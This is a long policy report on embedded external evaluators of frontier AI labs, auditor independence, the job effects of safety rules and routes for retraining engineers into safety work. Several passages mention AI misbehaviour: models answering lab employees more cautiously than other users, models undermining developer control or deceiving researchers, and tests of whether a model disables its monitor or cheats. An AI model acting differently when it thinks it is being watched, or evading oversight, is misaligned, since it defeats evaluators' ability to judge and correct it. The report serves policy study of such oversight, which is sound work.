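Models are also becoming harder to test. In August, Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user seems to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI lab employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognized the user, but newer ones don't. A less experienced evaluator could easily mistake this caution for a sign that the model is safe.

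### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack, because the behavior arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells its services in this field, but the argument is sound for any danger that appears while a company is still training a model or using it internally. Even a three-week visit by one person from METR uncovered several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents.

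Anthropic went further in October, when it gave six METR staff access close to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Сизов (2026) reports the terms in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The METR team gets company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

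OpenAI's arrangements, announced in November, are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors with separate tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
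- Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

The limits on talking to staff are the most serious weakness, because an engineer who fears for their job will probably keep quiet if OpenAI has to be involved. Suppose an OpenAI engineer wants to tell Apollo's team that someone switched off a safety monitor for a week. If the engineer isn't on a pre-approved list, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before the two can have a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

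Even if they do talk, Apollo can't publish what it heard unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), do let it say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a finding, but it can't do so just because the finding is unfavorable.

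Transluce's embedded assessment pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks, starting in early December. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can request redactions. Transluce will also have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The agreement forbids it to publish results about such models, but if it found that one of them was deceiving researchers, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

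In September, Sam Altman promised assessors "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The critics are right that this falls short of the promise, since Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees with them but is still glad that credible outsiders are doing useful work that OpenAI didn't have to allow.

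Both companies' programs share a weakness that better terms wouldn't fix. Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its examiners after a bad report. Amodei's proposed legislation would give embedded evaluators a similar status, but until something like it passes, an evaluator who wants to return next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

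### What threatens an auditor's independence

Illinois forbids Larch from tying its auditor's fee to the findings, but Larch can still hire a different auditor next year, which puts pressure on the current one to be lenient. A regulator could remove most of that pressure by collecting fees from all developers and assigning the auditors itself.

Some evaluators avoid the problem by refusing the money. Transluce is taking no payment for its OpenAI pilot. METR is funded mainly by donations and won't accept any from employees of frontier AI companies, but it does use large amounts of free computing from those companies. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise the limit on how much text its AI tools could process, which eventually rose from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. OpenAI agreed, but a company under investigation could slow the work considerably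 by taking a week to answer.

Donors to evaluators can have interests of their own. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how money and people move between AI companies, charities concerned with AI risk, and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that promotes independent evaluation. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes AEF-1, the forum's standard for independence, for letting an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These ties give evaluators a motive to be lenient, but they don't prove that anyone has been. METR's report that Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research led to calls for new regulation, a result that an evaluator serving AI companies' interests would be unlikely to seek. Disclosing donors' stakes would still be worthwhile and would take little effort.

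Friendships between auditors and lab staff are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR might have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if the rules for accountants applied, since accountants generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Embedded auditors are also likely to make new friends at the company. Chiodo describes auditors who go to staff drinks on Friday night and find it hard to criticize people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

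Yet Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are useless without someone to explain them. Keeping auditors away from staff would protect their independence but weaken the audit. Rotating auditors between companies every year or so seems a better compromise, though each new team would lose time learning how the company works.

An evaluator may also hope for a job at the company being evaluated. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who leaves an AI company to found an evaluation group, then receives an offer from the same company, at four times his salary, while evaluating it. Bak-Coleman complains that the AEF-1 check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, and OpenAI's terms for its assessors include one.

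A long cooling-off period would reduce an already small supply of auditors. Suppose 200 people can do this work and 80 of them left a frontier developer within the past two years. Barring people from all audits for two years after they leave a developer would leave 120. Barring them only from auditing their former employer would exclude far fewer, though someone who still held shares in that employer might be tempted to be hard on its rivals. The law could require them to sell the shares before they audit a rival.

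There is no agreement on who counts as a qualified auditor. METR published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* to explain that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything. People in neighboring fields have wanted clearer rules for years. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of 152 people involved in auditing algorithms, recommended compulsory independent audits against clearly defined standards. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) proposed permanent boards to develop such standards. *Ecosystem Requirements*, a report on AI accountability from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, relayed a recommendation that auditors be professionally licensed and inspected by others.

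Established assessment firms would like to fill the gap. Desai (2026), who heads the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, asks in the opinion article *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors under the White House accord. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so Desai would benefit from a rule that required accreditation. The question is still a good one because the accord has no minimum standards yet.

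A licensing exam for auditors could do harm if legislators introduced it now. Methods change so fast that the exam might test outdated techniques, and it would keep out good researchers who hadn't had time to take it. Regular inspection of auditors' finished work would adapt more easily to new methods. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the tests and check whether they reach the same conclusions.

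### What happened to financial auditing after 2002

Financial auditing went through a similar argument. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from the company. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which dealt with several of the threats that AI auditors now face.

The act barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It required the partner in charge of an audit to step aside after five years, and it required a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to hire the auditor. It also barred a firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top financial executives had worked on that audit within the past year. To check the auditors, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that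 sets standards and inspects audit firms, funded by mandatory fees on public companies and brokers.

The act increased demand for auditors by requiring them to judge larger companies' internal financial controls as well as their accounts, and audit fees rose sharply. But fewer firms were willing to do the work. The accounting researchers Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms had stopped auditing public companies after the act. The firms that left had worse records on average than those that stayed, and their former clients got stricter audits from new auditors.

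This is decent evidence that inspection improves auditing by driving out weak firms. The same effect would be less reassuring in AI evaluation, where losing two of the five or six capable organizations would be a serious loss.

Inspection also hasn't made audits reliably good. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed, although they deliberately pick many of the riskier ones. Inspection also didn't end the problems caused by staff moving from the board to the firms it inspects. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired former staff of the board and used leaked information about which of its audits the inspectors planned to review. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

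*AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) draws on financial auditing to argue for government-mandated AI audits by professionals who follow established standards. The comparison is a fair guide to rules on independence, but it understates how hard it will be to find auditors. When Congress changed how financial auditors worked in 2002, the United States already had licensed accountants, large audit firms and decades of written standards. Illinois expects its first frontier AI audits to begin in 13 months, though AI auditing has no comparable licensing, firms or body of standards.

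The treatment of smaller companies is a more useful precedent. Regulators repeatedly postponed the requirement for an audit of internal controls for the smallest public companies, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. An AI law could similarly start with deep evaluations of the two or three leading developers and add others as more evaluators became available.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a bill along these lines. Jacobs told Irwin that it would phase in a full system of outside verifiers, with the government doing some of the verification in the meantime. But the government would be recruiting from the same small pool of candidates, probably for less money.

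## What happens to engineers and researchers whose work is restricted

Most of the safety rules now under discussion would barely change the work of the people who build frontier models. A cap on research compute is the main exception, because capabilities researchers can't do much without chips. Such a cap would probably affect only thousands of people, but some could lose more than a year's pay. AI itself may well change these jobs more than any safety law does.

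### Who builds AI, and who only uses it

Estimates of the American AI workforce differ by a factor of more than 50, depending on who is counted. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), puts it at about 519,000 people in March 2026, or 0.3% of American workers. CSET's previous method, which counted whole occupations, would give nearly 28 million.

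The new definition covers jobs that require specialized knowledge and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. These workers design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy models, or build the software around them. The definition excludes lawyers who draft contracts with a chatbot and programmers whose jobs AI may change.

To get their figure, Rathinam and Kinoshita trained a program to recognize AI development jobs and ran it on 485 million American job advertisements. It found 331,445 advertisements for such jobs in 2025, or 0.8% of that year's total. They then assumed that AI developers make up the same share of each occupation's workers as of its advertisements. For example, 52% of advertisements for data scientists were for AI development, so they counted 52% of data scientists as AI developers. Nobody has tested this assumption directly for AI jobs. It probably makes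 the total too high, since a growing field has a larger share of advertisements than of workers.

Only a small part of the 519,000 American AI developers work on frontier models. Anthropic had roughly 5,000 employees of all kinds in June, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, a web article that gives no audited figure. Even if six companies each had 5,000 people working on frontier models, the total would be 30,000, or about 6% of the 519,000. The number doing capabilities research must be smaller still.

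Many engineers at start-ups that build on frontier models also count as AI developers, but the rules don't cover their employers because they don't train such models. The rules still affect these engineers by changing the price, quality and timing of the models they rent.

The people who build and run data centers mostly fall outside CSET's definition. Their work depends on how much compute developers buy, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone has committed to roughly $800 billion of it. A chip needs the same power and cooling whether it trains a model or runs one for customers. Electricians and chip workers would therefore lose their jobs under a cap on research only if developers bought less compute because they couldn't sell what they no longer used for research.

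### What different rules would do to the work

The state disclosure laws are new and compute caps are still only proposals, so we have to infer their effects on jobs from what each rule restricts. Suppose Larch, the invented developer from earlier sections, employs 1,000 technical workers, of whom 400 do capabilities research.

A disclosure law would change little. If each of the 1,000 spent five hours a year recording tests and answering the safety team's questions, the total would be less than three full-time jobs. Larch would have no reason to hire fewer people or pay them less. Researchers would notice the law mainly if Larch's safety framework included a promise that affected them, for example that no new model would write research code until the safety team had tested it. They would then have to wait for a colleague's approval several times a year.

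Delaying a release for a month wouldn't threaten researchers' jobs either, because they could carry on with the next model. The engineers preparing the launch would need other work, such as improving the old model. A year's delay would be more serious, because Larch would lose revenue and probably hire fewer people, and the shares that some employees receive as part of their pay might lose value.

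Start-ups are more vulnerable to a release delay than Larch is. A start-up with $3 million that spends $250,000 a month has a year to find customers. If its product needs an ability that only Larch's new model has, a three-month delay uses up a quarter of that time, and the start-up may lay off engineers before the model arrives. But a start-up whose product already works on older models could gain from the delay, because Larch couldn't use the new model to launch a competing product. Start-ups can plan around a fixed 30-day review much more easily than around a sudden withdrawal like the one in June.

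A cap on research compute would have the largest effect. Suppose it forced Larch to cut capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 15%. If each researcher still needed as much compute as before, Larch would have enough for 94 of its 400 researchers. It probably wouldn't dismiss the other 306, since it could divide the remaining compute among all 400. They would then spend longer planning and run fewer, smaller experiments.

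A cap would make some people more valuable, particularly those who are good at choosing experiments or finding algorithms that get more out of each operation. Specialists in very large training runs would have less to do, although some could help Larch serve its customers, since serving customers also takes huge numbers of chips. Beginners might do worst, because they learn by running experiments and Larch would be reluctant to give scarce compute to someone still learning.

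Average pay for capabilities research would probably fall. Developers pay researchers so much partly because a good idea is worth more to a company that can use it on an enormous number of chips. But 15% of a growing total would also grow, so Larch would have a reason to keep people it expected to need again.

### What the Clean Air Act did to workers' pay

The closest measured precedent is air pollution regulation. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, a new standard for small particles of soot and dust left many counties in breach, and polluting plants in those counties had to reduce their emissions. Walker (2013), in *The Transitional Costs of Sectoral Reallocation*, studied what happened to workers at these plants.

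Walker followed workers from job to job, whereas earlier research had counted jobs. One study that Walker cites found that the 1970s amendments to the same act caused regulated industries to lose more than 500,000 jobs relative to unregulated ones. But a count of lost jobs can't show whether people found equally good work the next week or never worked again.

A working paper of the same name, Walker (2012), describes the method. The sample was 3 million people in Illinois, Maryland, Washington and Wisconsin who worked in manufacturing, electricity or gas in 1990. Walker compared workers at polluting plants in the newly regulated counties with workers at cleaner plants in the same counties and with workers at polluting plants elsewhere. A local slump would have hurt the cleaner plants too, and a national slump in heavy industry would have hurt polluting plants everywhere, so neither could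 explain losses only at polluting plants in the newly regulated counties.

Average earnings fell by more than 5% in the three years after the new rules and began to recover only after about five years, according to a summary of the published results, IZA's *Award-winning paper on the costs of environmental policy* (2016). The total loss per worker equaled 20% of annual earnings before the rules. Losses across all newly regulated plants came to more than $5.4 billion. Walker considers this small relative to the estimated benefits of the amendments, which were mostly better health.

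A minority of workers bore nearly all of the loss, so the average is misleading. In the working paper, workers who stayed with their employer had no measurable loss, while those who left within four years lost more than 130% of a year's pay over the study period. Employment at the regulated plants fell about 15% below its expected level. If 15 workers in 100 lose 130% of a year's pay and the rest lose nothing, the average loss is about 20% of a year's pay.

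The figure for workers who left is less reliable than the average because they differ from those who stayed, and some may have left by choice. Walker later revised down the working paper's estimate of the total loss, which was more than $9 billion, so its figure for workers who left may also be too high.

### Whether AI researchers would do better

Some of Walker's findings on workers at polluting plants suggest how AI researchers would fare, though the two industries have little in common. Workers who found a new job in the same industry and county lost far less in earnings than those who changed industry. An AI engineer who leaves a frontier developer has a good chance of finding such a job, since employers advertised more than 330,000 AI development jobs in 2025 and many of them are in the same few cities. Walker also thinks that dense cities and the booming economy of the late 1990s helped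 people recover faster than workers usually do after mass layoffs.

In other ways AI researchers could do worse than steelworkers, who could look for the same job in a county without the new rules. A national compute cap would apply to every large developer, so a specialist in training runs of 10^26 operations might find that every other American employer had cut the same work. Foreign researchers on H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers, would also have to find a new sponsor, generally within 60 days of losing their jobs.

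Engineers and researchers who kept their jobs could still lose money. Walker suggests that wages held steady for workers who stayed partly because unions often negotiate manufacturing pay several years ahead. An AI company's share price, however, could fall on the day a cap became law, reducing the value of any shares its employees held.

If a cap forced 2,000 researchers earning $400,000 a year out of their jobs, and each lost 130% of a year's pay, they would lose about $1 billion in total. A government could afford to compensate them for part of this, but it might struggle to persuade voters to agree. Walker found that workers' losses under the Clean Air Act far exceeded the size of the programs meant to compensate them.

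### Work that AI is already taking over

Anthropic's documents for its stock market listing have made the automation of technical work much more visible. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported from the October filing that Claude, the company's AI model, now writes 90% of its own code. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported from an updated version of the filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that from July to September each engineer contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. People still direct the development of new models.

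Even if Claude writes 90% of Anthropic's code, Anthropic doesn't need 90% fewer engineers, because writing code is only part of their job. An engineer might have spent 40% of the week writing code and the rest deciding what to build, testing it and reviewing colleagues' work. Claude would then free 36% of the week, minus the time spent checking its code. A company with a fixed amount of software to build would still need at least 64 of every 100 engineers. Anthropic's output of code grew enormously, so the amount it had to build evidently wasn't fixed. More code isn't necessarily more useful work, but if each engineer achieves more, a company may want to hire more of them.

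Beginners seem to be in a weaker position than experienced staff. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to compare jobs with high and low exposure to AI. An earlier version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), lists software engineering and customer service among the highly exposed jobs. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

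The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and it had little effect on base pay. It was concentrated in jobs where AI tends to do the task instead of helping a person do it. The three economists think AI may be better at reproducing knowledge that people can write down than skills they learn from practice, which would explain why experience protects workers.

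They don't claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, partly predates the wide use of AI, and is larger in their sample than in national surveys.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that unemployment among new graduates as a whole did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026 compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Both this and the earlier finding could be right, because a computer science graduate who can't get a programming job and becomes a teacher is missing from the payrolls of software companies but isn't unemployed.

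Frontier safety laws can't explain most of the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. The gap had already reached 15% by July 2025, six months before California's SB 53 took effect. It also remains when they exclude technology companies and computer occupations, which such laws affect most directly.

Future layoffs at a frontier developer may be harder to explain, because managers could blame a new law for cuts they had already planned. A compute cap would affect experienced researchers at a handful of companies, while automation has so far reduced the hiring of beginners at many companies. If experienced capabilities researchers lost work at the capped companies but not at smaller labs, the cap would be the likelier cause. But if the smaller labs were hiring the researchers who had left, this comparison would overstate the cap's harm to researchers. Walker had to consider the same problem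 with workers who moved from regulated plants to unregulated ones.

### Whether slower AI progress would protect technical jobs

Rules that slow AI down would probably do little for programmers who fear automation. Existing models already write most of Anthropic's code, and the pacing proposals would not withdraw them. Other companies would keep learning to use these models.

The delays to future models would be modest too. Lifland estimates that even a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all office work by at most about five months. Someone whose job was about to disappear would earn several more months' salary but would still lose the job.

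At frontier developers, a waiting period and a compute cap could affect jobs in opposite ways. In the earlier example, a waiting period left Larch's researchers working at 2.5 times their unaided speed instead of 3 times. Larch would then need 480 researchers to do what 400 could have done at the higher speed, assuming it had enough chips for them all. The waiting period would make human researchers slightly more valuable, while a cap would leave most of them with too little compute to do their usual work. Researchers who wanted AI to slow down would therefore have a selfish reason to prefer the waiting period.

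A cap might speed up automation at other companies. If Larch moved all the compute it could no longer use for capabilities research to serving customers, their share of its compute would rise from 19% to 68%. Larch might have to lower its prices to sell it all. Cheaper AI would make it easier for other companies to automate customer service and routine programming, while the cap delayed the next generation of models.

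Requiring people to approve important research decisions would protect jobs more directly, but only a few. Anthropic doesn't expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build successive frontier models without meaningful human oversight. According to Europa Press, Anthropic is considering changes to its safety policy to keep people in charge. But Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as a plan to have AI improve itself, and as a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Such competition would pressure a company to remove any human approval that slowed it down, unless the law required that approval.

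### What AI workers have asked for

In July, 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of its own development. It does not ask the government to protect their jobs. It says that society may need "the option to buy time", and that the world does not yet have the tools to slow down deliberately.

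News reports disagreed about whether the statement called for a slowdown. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, said it did. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, wrote that it does not ask anyone to pause or slow down now. The wording supports Stan, since people can want the ability to slow AI development without wanting to slow it now.

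Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

The list of names includes supporters outside safety research, such as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, whose companies depend on capabilities work. But people this senior are unlikely to lose their jobs because of a cap on research compute, and a new researcher might feel differently about the cap.

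The statement is weak evidence of what most AI workers think. The signatories chose themselves, and their number equals only about 0.2% of CSET's estimate of American AI developers. Employees who disagreed had no opposing statement to sign. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, so their staff took little risk by signing, and some may have found it awkward to refuse. The statement also appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which may have made people more worried than usual.

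The letter doesn't mention a specific rule, so a person could sign it and still oppose a compute cap. An anonymous survey of randomly chosen staff would be more informative, particularly if it asked whether they would support a cap that cut their own team's compute by three quarters.

### Protection for people who report problems

Engineers are often the first to know that their company has broken a safety rule, but if they report it, they could lose their jobs and their shares could fall in value. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped those terms.

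SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. They can report to California's Attorney General, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report problems internally and tell them each month what the company has done about their report.

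Most capabilities researchers don't have that kind of job. Suppose one of Larch's training engineers finds out that colleagues have given an untested model control of important computers. If Larch's published framework forbids this, Larch has broken the law, and California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach. If the framework doesn't cover it, there may be no breach to report, and the engineer would then have much weaker protection than a colleague on the safety team who reported the same danger.

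European law covers a wider range of people. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to reports of AI Act breaches, and it protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff. But it too is of little use to someone who sees a danger when no rule has been broken.

A compute cap would make whistleblower protection more important, because the engineers who schedule a company's chips would be most likely to notice capabilities work disguised as something else. A law that protected only safety staff would not cover these engineers.

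Legislators could also reward people who report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects to people whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. SB 53's largest fine is $1 million per violation, so a 30% reward would be at most $300,000 per violation. That is less than the midpoint of METR's salary range for evaluators, so it might not persuade a well-paid researcher to risk a career. A much higher maximum fine would make rewards more attractive.

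### Whether researchers would leave

Some evidence from other fields suggests that talented people move to escape rules that restrict their work. In 1985 Michigan accidentally lifted its ban on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival. Matt Marx, Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming found in 2015 that this led inventors to leave for states that don't enforce such agreements. The effect was strongest among inventors whose work was most influential. But moving to another country is much harder than moving to another state.

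American restrictions on stem cell research are a closer comparison, because they limited the research itself. In 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for work on human embryonic stem cells. The economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated in 2012 that American output in the field then fell 35% to 40% below the level they would otherwise have expected, mostly between 2001 and 2003. Researchers at elite American institutions, and those with foreign partners, led the recovery. Foreign collaborations let researchers keep their jobs in the United States while doing work that the government would not fund.

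Frontier AI researchers would find it hard to continue restricted work by moving to a country with looser rules, since they would need a great deal of compute there as well as a willing partner. They would have a stronger reason to leave if a cap applied only to American developers and a foreign company with a large data center offered to match their pay.

Researchers might find it simpler to join a smaller American company. California's proposed SB 27 would cover only developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. Researchers frustrated by the cap at Larch could start a company that spent $900 million, and their colleagues could easily follow because California does not enforce non-compete agreements. This would protect their careers but weaken the rule, because they would bring much of what they had learned about building frontier models.

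## Retraining technical workers for safety work

A capabilities researcher who loses compute to a regulatory cap could move to safety work instead of leaving for a smaller company. An experienced training engineer could probably do useful work for an evaluator within a few months, while a software developer who has never trained a model would need about a year. The main obstacle is a shortage of teachers, because the people best able to teach newcomers are busy testing models.

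### Skills that carry over and skills to learn

Much of the daily work in safety is the same as in training models. To find out whether a model will switch off the software that monitors it, an evaluator writes code that puts the model in that situation hundreds of times, runs it on many chips and works out why some of the runs crashed. Someone who has spent ten years on training runs can already do all of this.

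| Skill | Use in capabilities work | Use in safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | Compare two training methods | Measure how often a model misbehaves |
| Training infrastructure | Keep thousands of chips busy | Spot capabilities work disguised as something else |
| Debugging | Find out why a training run failed | Find out why a model cheated, or reconstruct an incident |
| Security | Keep thieves away from the weights | Also stop the model itself from getting past controls |

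Test design is the least familiar part of safety work for most capabilities researchers. They usually want to know whether a change makes a model better on average, whereas safety testers often look for rare failures. A model that passes 300 tests in a row might still fail 1% of the time, since a model with that failure rate has about a one in twenty chance of passing them all. At a million uses a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures daily.

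Tests with people also need large samples. Suppose 10% of amateurs can complete a step in making a virus without AI, and 20% can with help from the model built by Larch, the invented developer from earlier sections. Larch needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 20 in each, it would usually miss the effect, and an inexperienced tester might report that the model was safe.

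Threat modeling means working out who might misuse a model, what steps they would take and which safeguards would have to fail. Without it, an engineer might spend weeks testing whether a model can explain a recipe already in textbooks, and never test whether it can help with the laboratory step that stops amateurs.

An engineer who finds a gap in the logs asks the colleague responsible and usually believes the answer. Engineers who retrain as auditors have to learn to ask for proof instead, and to keep a record that someone else can check. They also have to learn to write for officials, who can't act on "no significant effect" unless they are told how large an effect the test could have missed.

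### How long three people would need

Nobody seems to have measured how long these moves take. The estimates below are rough, and assume full-time study with a good supervisor.

| Person | Useful under supervision | Able to lead a project |
|---|---|---|
| Senior training engineer | 3 to 4 months | 9 to 12 months |
| General software developer | About 12 months | 2 to 3 years |
| Compliance auditor, checking whether a company kept its promises | About 3 months | 6 to 12 months |
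| Compliance auditor, judging whether the tests were good enough | 18 to 24 months | Only with a technical partner |

The engineer would spend about a month on test design and threat modeling, then two or three months helping with someone else's evaluation. The developer would need three months to learn to train and examine small models, three more for supervised research and six for a longer project.

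How long an auditor needs to retrain depends heavily on what the law requires. In Illinois, auditors check whether a company kept its own promises, which an experienced auditor could do after a month learning how developers train models and two months shadowing a colleague. According to Irwin, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have auditors judge whether the largest developers' practices are good enough. Pairing an auditor with an engineer would be quicker than teaching either of them the other's profession.

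The selection formula of MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, gives some support for the gap between the engineer and the developer. For applicants to its experimental track, MATS gave research skill half the weight, technical skill 35% and soft skills 15%. It multiplied the research score by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in a neighboring field and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one. Suppose the engineer comes from a neighboring field and the developer from a distant one. The engineer scores 8 out of 10 for research and 8.6 for technical skill, the developer scores 3 and 5.4, and both score 6 for soft skills. The engineer's total is then 7.3 and the developer's 3.7. The field penalty lowers the engineer's total by only 0.6 of a point, and research accounts for most of the gap between the two. But the formula reflects what MATS thinks matters, and nobody has shown that it predicts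 who becomes a good evaluator.

### The routes that exist now

The simplest way to retrain technical workers for safety work is to transfer them within a developer. Anthropic is moving more than 100 people toward safety and security, about as many as MATS takes in one cohort. The transferred employees keep their pay and shares and can learn from colleagues who already do the work, but none of them becomes an outside inspector.

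MATS is the best documented outside route. Fellows work with a mentor in Berkeley or London for 12 weeks, and MATS gives each of them housing, a stipend of $1,250 a week and $2,000 a week for compute. The stipend and compute money total $39,000 per fellow, before housing, meals and staff. More than 80% of fellows who apply for a 6- to 12-month extension get one. *MATS Research*, a listing by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, gives the stipend for the winter 2027 program as about $19,000.

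About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS program and about 120 received offers, or one in 18. Each cohort has around 100 mentors, so MATS could not triple its intake with more money alone. The extra mentors would have to come from the organizations that are already short of evaluators.

Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI safety, compares MATS with several other programs. Its figures are secondhand, but they show how differently the programs describe success.

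| Program | Length | Support | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, with a possible extension | $1,250 a week, housing and compute | 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security |
| Anthropic Fellows | 6 months | $2,100 a week | Anthropic hired more than 40% full-time |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | £11,000 | All five papers from summer 2024 appeared at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference |
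| SPAR | 3 months, part-time and remote | Varies | Some papers at leading conferences |
| ARENA | 5 weeks | Housing and travel | Some alumni work at Apollo Research and METR |

Only the first two report the share of participants who got jobs. ARENA names a few successful graduates, but an applicant can't estimate the odds of getting a job from those examples. The Anthropic figure also doesn't specify what the fellows were hired to do.

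To its credit, MATS also publishes less flattering results. Its website says that 80% of alumni now work in the field, but according to a MATS announcement from this year, that figure covers only people who graduated before 2025 and so have had longer to find work. In a MATS review of fellows who took the extension in spring 2024, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months and 17% had no job. Most had hoped to join a frontier developer, but the review found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join one and did. The job market for safety researchers has improved since then.

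In a 2025 MATS survey, 32 alumni said the program had improved their skills, 30 said it had strengthened their résumé, 24 said it had given them contacts and 21 said it had given them a reference from their mentor. A senior engineer already has a good résumé and probably knows people at several developers, so a short apprenticeship on a real evaluation might be more useful than a fellowship aimed at people starting out.

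University courses are a slower route into safety work. Stanford has offered an introductory class on AI safety, and the University of York in England has long taught engineers from industries such as rail and aviation to write safety cases, usually in a master's degree that takes a year full-time. The degree could suit a developer or someone who wants to work for a regulator.

Professional certificates are cheaper and quicker. ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, introduced one in AI auditing in 2025 for people who already hold an audit qualification. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers one in AI governance. Each ends in an exam that costs several hundred dollars. The certificates teach compliance auditors the vocabulary, but candidates can pass without having tested a model.

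### What retraining has done for other workers

The United States has retrained displaced workers for more than 60 years, with disappointing results. In a 2025 commentary for the Brookings Institution, *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, Julian Jacobs argues that governments should be skeptical of retraining as a response to AI.

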